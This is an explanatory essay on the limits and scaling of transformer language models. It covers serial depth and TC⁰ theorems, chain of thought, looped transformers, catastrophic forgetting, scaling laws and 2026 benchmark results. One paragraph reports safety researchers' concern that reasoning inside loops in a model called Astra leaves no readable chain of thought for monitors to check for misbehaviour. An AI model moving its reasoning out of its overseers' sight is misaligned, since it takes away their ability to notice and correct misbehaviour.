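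A 13-fold gain would cut Kimi K2's multiple of a five-year-old's language exposure from 200,000 to about 15,000. It would cut the multiple for induction heads from 32–64 to 2.5–5. Neither reduction is certain, because the experiments did not test when induction heads form and used far less text than commercial developers do.

So far, changes to training have produced the largest measured gains in data efficiency. More parameters helped only up to a limit, and extra computation helped mainly after researchers changed how they used it. Architecture has mattered too. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists modified architectures among the most consistent sources of improvement in the first BabyLM round, along with new training objectives and better preparation of the text. But these were mostly still transformers. Using a different architecture has not solved the problem either, since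 recurrent networks trained on conversation with children also failed to learn how to form questions.

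## What does the brain do that a single forward pass cannot?

Even a transformer that learned language from as few words as a child hears would differ from a brain in two ways. Signals in the cortex can travel around the same loops for as long as a problem takes, while a forward pass always ends after the same number of layers. Synapses also keep changing throughout life, while a deployed model's parameters stay fixed after training. Adding heads or parameters to each layer would not obviously remove either difference.

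If a neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond to its input, the 96 layers of GPT-3 correspond to roughly half a second of brain activity, enough time for a quick glance. But a person can think about a problem for an hour, which at the same rate allows 720,000 sequential steps.

### Why the number of layers matters

Five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order after a list of rearrangements. One rearrangement might move the first cup to the third place, the third to the fifth and the fifth to the first. A person working alone would follow the list one rearrangement at a time, so a list of 1,000 would take 1,000 steps. A large team could be much faster. One member would merge the first two rearrangements into one while another merged the third and fourth, and so on down the list. This would leave 500 rearrangements after one round, 250 after two and one after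 ten.

Each transformer layer is like one of the team's rounds, because it processes all tokens at once. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, but a model with a fixed number of layers will eventually run out of them as the list grows.

Computer scientists use the name TC⁰ for the class of problems that a highly parallel method of this kind can solve. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve it using the same number of layers for inputs of any length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the circuit can grow wider as the input gets longer, as long as the number of gates stays below some fixed power of the input's length. For example, deciding whether most votes in an election are "yes" is in TC⁰ because one majority gate can do it.

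Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention mostly requires adding many numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of steps, and a circuit of fixed depth can also compute the feedforward network. Stacking 96 such layers makes a deeper circuit, but its depth doesn't depend on the length of the text.

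The five-cup problem probably lies outside TC⁰. A known shortcut puts the four-cup version inside TC⁰, but nobody has found one for five cups, and most experts believe, without proof, that none exists. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

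Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that makes large training runs practical also limits what one forward pass can compute.

### What the limit assumes

The theorem depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. It allows the bits per number to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to number every position. GPT-3's 2,048 tokens need 11 bits. If the precision stays fixed while the text gets longer, transformers fall into an even weaker class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision, which no real chip has, to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can.

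The theorem also concerns texts of unlimited length, while real models have a maximum. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, therefore asked how many layers a text of a given length requires. They studied all tasks that, like the cups, involve updating one of a fixed number of states after each symbol. For n symbols, a transformer can do this with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

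where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's own figures, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding.) A text that fills GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would need 49 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. In principle, then, a model of GPT-3's depth could follow the cups through any list it can read. The formula shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them, and a real model also needs its layers for other work.

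To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They measured the longest sequence for which each model was still at least 95 per cent accurate. With a width (the number of entries in each token's vector) of 512, the relation between the number of layers d and the length n was close to

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so about five more layers doubled the length a model could handle. Width helped far less. In models with six layers, doubling it added only about seven symbols. According to the fitted formulas, a model with 24 layers can handle about 313 symbols. A six-layer model would need vectors with about 700 trillion entries to do the same. That is an extrapolation far beyond the widths they tested, which went up to 1,024, but it illustrates why a larger transformer is not necessarily a better one for this kind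 of task.

The same paper shows that depth also helps a transformer determine whether a path connects two points in a network, a task similar to checking whether a conclusion follows through a chain of logical steps. According to the paper, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. But the method needs n³ extra tokens as working space for n points. A window of 100,000 tokens would have room for only 46 points, so window length becomes the limit long before the number of layers does.

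### How a chain of thought adds depth

A transformer can also solve the cup problem by writing down the order of the cups after every instruction. Each forward pass then only has to read the latest order, apply one instruction and write the result, which takes few layers. Because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence.

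*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that writes t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the gain is proportional to the length of the chain. It also sets an upper limit by proving that an ordinary computer can reproduce whatever the model does with t tokens and an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. The table combines these results with those Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

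| Length of the chain of thought | Example for an input of 1,000 symbols | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Grows with log n | 10 tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Grows with n | 1,000 tokens | Also every task that updates a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
| Grows with a power of n | 1 million tokens, for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
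| Unlimited | Any number | Anything a computer can compute |

These proofs assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain. They also use a simplified form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly modified way of rescaling vectors between steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention is enough for the last row of the table.

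In practice, a long chain takes a lot of compute, and errors can accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Each written token also carries little information. A choice among GPT-4's 100,277 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the vector for a single token in GPT-3 takes up almost 200,000 bits. Attention still gives later tokens access to the earlier vectors, but only the written token returns to the first layer.

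### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gets more depth without writing out intermediate tokens, by running some of its layers several times for each token. Each round receives the complete vectors from the previous one. This design, also called recurrent depth, resembles the cortex's loops more closely than an ordinary forward pass does. The idea dates from 2018, but developers have only recently applied it to large language models.

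*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that looped models, which run a few layers several times, did almost as well on simple reasoning tasks as ordinary models with the same total depth and several times as many parameters. They were worse at predicting text and memorising. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that run their layers four times. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched other models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Controlled experiments suggested that Ouro stored no more knowledge than other models of its size but used it better.

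These comparisons understate the computation that looping requires. Running a layer four times takes as much computation as running four different layers once each. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) therefore argues that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should be compared with ordinary models of about 10.4 billion parameters. The models Ouro matched were close to that size, so looping had saved memory but not computation.

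Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate. They trained 116 small models with up to eight loops and fitted a scaling law in which a looped model counts as having

N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

parameters, where N_once is the number it uses once per token, N_loop the number in the repeated layers, and r the number of loops. If the exponent were 1, running a layer twice would be as good as having two layers. At 0.46, four loops make the repeated parameters worth about 1.9 times their number. A looped model with 410 million parameters was about as good at predicting text as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. A different way of passing information between loops raised the exponent to 0.65.

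Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge, whereas looping helps more with reasoning. Their largest run also used several hundred times less computation than GPT-3's training. But newer work at a larger scale points to the same conclusion. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a looped model came close to an ordinary one with 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension. The looped model had 37 per cent as many parameters and needed the same computation to run, but 1.4 times as much to train.

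Looping can also replace part of a written chain of thought. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a transformer with L loops can do the same computation with L times fewer written tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) offers practical evidence from a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, and from a research version in which the number of loops can vary. Without a chain of thought, the research version could handle tasks up to 16 seconds long with one loop and 37 seconds long with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with, but more loops did not improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge.

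More loops do not always help. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and even finished solutions. The paper's remedy is a connection that learns how much of each update to accept. With it, a model of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9 per cent of very hard sudokus and was still improving after 20,000 steps. Such a model resembles a person who keeps working on a puzzle more than a fixed stack of layers does. But the same method solved only 13.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires inferring new rules from a few examples.

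Looping has reached the largest commercial models too. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of its Astra model. Safety researchers objected because they rely on reading a model's chain of thought to notice misbehaviour, and reasoning inside loops leaves no text to read. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down most of a long argument.

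The limit on serial depth therefore applies to a single forward pass, not to every use of a transformer. Scaling raises the limit when developers add layers, but making the layers wider helps little. Letting the model write a chain of thought, which is a change in how it is used, removes the limit in principle. Looping is a modest change to the architecture that provides extra depth with less memory and fewer written tokens, but the transformer could reach that depth without it.

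### Why further training erases old knowledge

The second difference is harder to get around. A deployed model can use whatever is in its context, but a conversation doesn't change its parameters. The obvious remedy is to keep training it on new experience, but the same parameters store many things at once, so changing them for a new task can make the model worse at an old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network one set of additions and then another, and it lost the first.

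A model with two parameters can show how learning a new example erases an old one. Suppose the model multiplies the first entry of its input by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the results. With parameters (2, 0), it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 0 for (1, 0). Because the second entry of this input is zero, training changes only w₁, which falls to 0. The model now outputs 0 for (1, 1) as well, which is wrong. The parameters (0, 2) give the correct output for both inputs, and training on the two examples in turn would have found them. Training on the new example alone cannot, because it never changes w₂.

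Mixing old examples with new ones is an effective remedy for forgetting, but a language model's old examples total trillions of tokens, so the developer has to choose which to repeat. The brain may do something similar. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so can fit them in among older memories.

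Another approach protects the parameters that matter most for old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a version of it in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

wᵢ* is the old value of a parameter, Fᵢ estimates how important it was for the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both parameters matter equally for the old answer. If the penalty has the same weight as the new error, training settles at (1, 0) and the model answers 1 to both questions, having half learned the new fact and half forgotten the old one. The method treats each parameter separately, so it misses the solution of lowering one and raising the other.

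Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022, mostly with image recognition, that pretrained networks became more resistant to forgetting as they grew. Yun Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that among language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more, possibly because they performed better to begin with.

### What contexts and notes can replace

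Users usually give a model new information by putting it in the context rather than by changing the parameters. In 2024, for example, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, for the models they tested, nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations.

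A context also fills up. Some models accept a million tokens, which is about as much language as a child in a talkative home hears in 23 days. For anything longer, the model or the software around it has to select what to keep. Often the model writes notes, saves them in files and searches them later. Notes work well for facts, decisions and instructions, and a model can share them with other models, which a person can't do with memories.

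Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays notices things that no written rule would have pointed out, and a new doctor does not gain that skill by reading the first doctor's notes. Notes also help only if the model looks for them, and reading them uses tokens each time. Looking up facts has a similar limit. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini makes up for its limited factual knowledge by using search and other tools. This is a sensible way to build a small model, but searching adds nothing to the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

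### Methods for lasting learning

Newer methods change the parameters with less forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with memory layers, in which a large table of parameters replaces part of the network and each token uses only a few entries. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the entries that those facts used much more heavily than ordinary text does. The model's score on older questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training on the new facts, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With the selective updates, the score fell by only 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

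That is a large improvement, though an 11 per cent loss would be serious if it happened after every round of learning. The method also needs a different architecture, because a model without memory layers has no such table, and its facts are spread over parameters it uses for nearly everything.

Another problem is that a model learns very little from reading a text once. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues worked on this in 2025. They had a model answer questions about a passage that was not in its context. It got 32.7 per cent right before seeing the passage and 33.5 per cent after training on it. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write its own study material, mainly statements that follow from the passage. After training on this material, it got 47 per cent right. Rewriting text had also helped in the experiments on data efficiency. But when the model learned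 a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones declined.

Both experiments used factual questions, which are easy to score. To learn what an employee learns in a year, a model would also have to improve at tasks, identify which lessons apply elsewhere and discard outdated information. This would require many successive updates, and in a commercial service each user's model might need different ones.

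Scaling has not closed this gap. Changing how the transformer is used closes part of it, because contexts and notes can carry explicit information from one task to the next. Lasting changes to what the model can do will require a new learning procedure and perhaps a new architecture, as with memory layers, and neither counts as "scaling alone", even in the wide sense.

### A prediction from 2020

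The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised several of these issues in a 2020 essay, published a few months after GPT-3. He thought the cortex understands the world by searching through a large collection of generative models, each of which predicts sensory input or the output of other models. Contradictory models compete until a consistent set remains. On this view, a transformer learns to imitate the results of that search but isn't built to perform it. He expected this to cause three weaknesses, though he stressed that his confidence was very low. In 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still agreed with most of the essay. It is still useful as a test because he predicted what transformers would be bad at before anyone could know.

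The first weakness was in learning new concepts, and Byrnes gave the example of quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. He was sure that a future GPT could learn to use the term from many texts, but doubted that it could do so if its training data contained just one good explanation, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. He accepted that a model could adapt quickly to what was in its context, but expected this to take it only a couple of steps beyond ideas that people already used often.

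He was largely right about training. Zweiger and colleagues measured a gain of less than one percentage point after training on a passage, which is the kind of result he expected, although better study material raised the gain to 14 points. He seems to have greatly underestimated what models can do within the context. In 2026, models solved open problems in mathematics, which usually takes more than a couple of steps from familiar ideas. But a model loses what it works out when the context ends, unless somebody saves it or trains the model on it.

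The second weakness was that a model with a fixed number of layers can't improve an answer by thinking longer, as people often can. This was correct for a single forward pass, and the theorems on TC⁰ later made it precise. It was wrong as a forecast of what transformers could do, because developers trained them to write long chains of thought. Hashim attributes most of the past two years' advances in reasoning to this technique. Byrnes had not ruled out such a solution. He said in a discussion of the essay that adding recurrence or an external memory to a transformer might fill the gaps he saw.

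Byrnes was least sure about the third weakness, that the imitation would break down in unfamiliar situations. For years there was good evidence for this. ARC-AGI-3, a test that combines logic puzzles with generalisation to new situations, was very hard for language models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that transformers cannot handle unfamiliar puzzles. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because Astra differs from Sol in its training as well as in its use of loops. Byrnes's prediction is also difficult to refute completely, because he did not say which situations would cause failures or how common they would be, and every system, including a person, fails in some unfamiliar situations.

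## How far has scaling carried transformers, and how much of the progress is due to scale?

The effect of scale is easier to isolate in next-token training than in a finished product such as Astra, because researchers can change the size of a small model and keep everything else the same.

### What ten times more computation buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the final prediction errors with the scaling law

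L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average surprisal per token in natural logarithms, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and it is above zero because a text can usually continue in several ways. The second term is the extra error from limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

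*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected slight errors in the original values, giving E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies the corrected values to Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' model, and to a model with ten times as much computation. The larger model has √10 (about 3.2) times as many parameters and tokens, which is close to the best way to divide the increase.

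| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Computation | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Error that always remains | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited parameters | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Error from limited text | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total error | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 13.9% | 14.6% |

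Ten times the computation removes about a third of the error that scale can remove, but only 2.7 per cent of the total error. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of the removable error that is left. According to the formula, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token cannot exceed 16.2 per cent on this kind of text, however large the model is.

An earlier fit, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used formulas without a term like E, so the predicted error would keep falling towards zero. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the earlier paper's exponent for computation as about 0.05, which means that ten times the computation would cut the error by 11 per cent. The 2020 paper also differed in advising developers to use most of any increase in computation for larger models. For ten times the computation,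 it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text.

GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By the corrected formula, its shortage of text added 0.132 to its error, more than twice the 0.059 added by its limited size. A model with 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would have used the same computation and predicted text better. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this idea by training Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, over 7 points more than Gopher.

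Besiroglu and colleagues found the error in the 2022 fit by reading data on 240 training runs off one of the paper's charts. The fitting program had stopped too early, and its formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) later reported systematic biases in another of the 2022 methods, which fits parabolas to runs with equal computation. The practical advice to increase parameters and training text together has held up better than the fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and still supported that advice.

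### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

An average improvement as small as 13.9 to 14.6 per cent can still matter, because it is measured over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given task. A model could lower its average error by learning the names of more footballers without getting better at algebra. Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks, because errors accumulate. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent raises its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

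To measure ability more directly, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Larger versions of Meta's Llama models score higher. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on the same two trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion parameters took ten times the computation of the one with 7 billion. The larger model scores 114 and the smaller one 98. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5. These scores are uncertain by several points, especially for small models.

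The Llama models also show that ability can diverge from a scaling law. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 116, slightly more than Llama 2 with 70 billion, and each took between 7 and 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The Chinchilla formula nevertheless predicts a lower error for Llama 2, 1.96 against 2.02. Better training text and fine-tuning probably made up the difference, and the formula includes neither. Its constants also apply only to one dataset and tokenizer, so errors measured on different texts are not directly comparable.

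### What models can do in December 2026

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best ECI score of ordinary models rose by 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of that week. Extrapolating the trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with 174 at the top of the 90 per cent range.

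The most striking results have been in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard research-level problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, while Claude did more of the work near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A proof of that length does not fit into a context of a million tokens, so the result also depended on software that could store and check the work.

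Results in other fields are less complete. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 grades a model's changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

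Models have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

Language models can also control a simulated humanoid robot to some extent. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on ten tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Few people would have predicted this from a model trained mainly on text, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much video or robot data its training included.

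### Unfamiliar games

Benchmarks of mathematics and coding can overlap with training data. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid this by using turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the comparison was originally with the second-best player, and that switching to the median raised scores slightly.

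ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent came from the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent therefore reflects both a better model and a better way of running it. When OpenAI tested Sol with settings similar to the adapter's, it scored higher than Claude Opus 5, which had 30.2 per cent.

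With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because a model might solve a game only after far more exploration. Astra instead wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next.

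By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3. Many other recent models score far lower. Inkling 2 Small solves 81.7 per cent of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scores only 2.6 per cent on the games, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10 per cent. So not every large transformer does well at unfamiliar games, though differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

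### Where people still lead

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of what people do has neither. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether a system can invent new ideas.

People may also learn more from practice than models do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a complex board game, and reported in July that AI struggled to improve from experience. That result predates GPT-6, and Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models learn much better within one session. Astra's play does not show that they retain a skill for months. That would require lasting changes to their parameters, which deployed models still lack.

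Models still use computers slowly and unreliably by office standards. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on an ordinary desktop, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes per task. People also use far less energy. ARC Prize calculates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of about nine games, while Astra's run, which scored 99.9 per cent, cost $18,817. Astra's figure covers a whole set of games and includes OpenAI's profit and hardware costs, but these can't account for most of the gap.

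### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

Developers used more computation each year while also improving their algorithms and data, so researchers have to separate the effects statistically or by experiment. They usually measure an algorithmic improvement by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from historical models that the total gain from better algorithms was more than 20,000-fold in about a decade. Computation grew about ten-million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The study attributed about a fifth of the algorithmic gain to the transformer.

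Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements by removing them from small models. Most changes, such as better ways of encoding position or rescaling vectors, each saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, but the team measured a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined the changes.

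They then compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at the highest error they compared to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Switching from the 2020 to the 2022 advice on dividing computation between parameters and text multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

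If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress came from the transformer, whose advantage grew as developers scaled it up. In that case, the transformer made extra computation much more useful, but its advantage would have stayed modest without that computation, so the progress can't be divided into separate shares for each. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes would change the result considerably.

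*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of newer models, also found that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier. It used a regression to separate the effect of training computation from the effects of techniques that all developers share and those particular to one company. But the study had to omit large proprietary models because their developers rarely publish parameter and token counts.

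*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, estimates that better software added 0.21 to 0.27 units of capability a year. Epoch AI puts the total rise at about 0.6 units a year, so software would account for 35 to 45 per cent and computation for most of the rest. The lower estimate has a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.41, so software could have contributed almost nothing or more than computation did. This version of the method also tends to overstate computation's contribution, because newer models have both more computation and better algorithms.

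"Software" in these studies includes better training text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a dataset whose creators reported a tenfold reduction in computation, though most of the older web datasets in the comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Epoch AI considers it possible that most software progress comes from better data, and warns that changing the assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Choosing better text doesn't count as scaling, even in the wide sense, but it doesn't change the transformer either.

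### Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and tools

Few of these studies cover reinforcement learning well, because it became important only in late 2024. The clearest comparisons are between models built on the same base. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. R1 scores 140 on the ECI and V3 scores 133, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that writes a long chain of thought scores 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly.

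Larger models without this training improved too, but less. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release, scored 138, compared with 129 for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 had reached 143 two months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, at a higher cost per answer.

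If the older trend had continued, it would account for 6 of the 14 points now gained each year, leaving 8 for everything that changed with reasoning models. Those 8 points are an upper estimate for the effect of reinforcement learning and longer thinking, since data and pretraining also improved. It is hard to say how much of that effect is due to scale, because running more reinforcement learning on the same kind of task is scaling in the wide sense, but designing new kinds of task or a better way of scoring answers is research.

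More thinking time has a smaller effect once a model has this training. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use more computation on each answer and score 0.3 to 3 points above the corresponding standard versions. On ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its standard score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. With the adapter, every setting scored at least 96.7 per cent, so preserving earlier reasoning mattered more than increasing reasoning effort.

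Software around a model can also compensate for its smaller size. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, without internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files, so it can continue when its context is full. It scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. The games differed from those in Astra's test, so the scores are not directly comparable, but few models of any size had passed 70 per cent. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and computation.

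Faisal reports that an even smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles, about the same as the general-purpose Inkling scored on ARC Prize's own list. Specialised training can replace a great deal of scale on one type of task, though a model trained this way can do little else.

### How much of the original transformer remains

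Most large open models still consist of attention and feedforward steps, but they no longer use every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many feedforward networks instead of one. A small router scores these "experts" for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, whose outputs are then added up. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that handles every token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this design roughly halves the computation needed for training.

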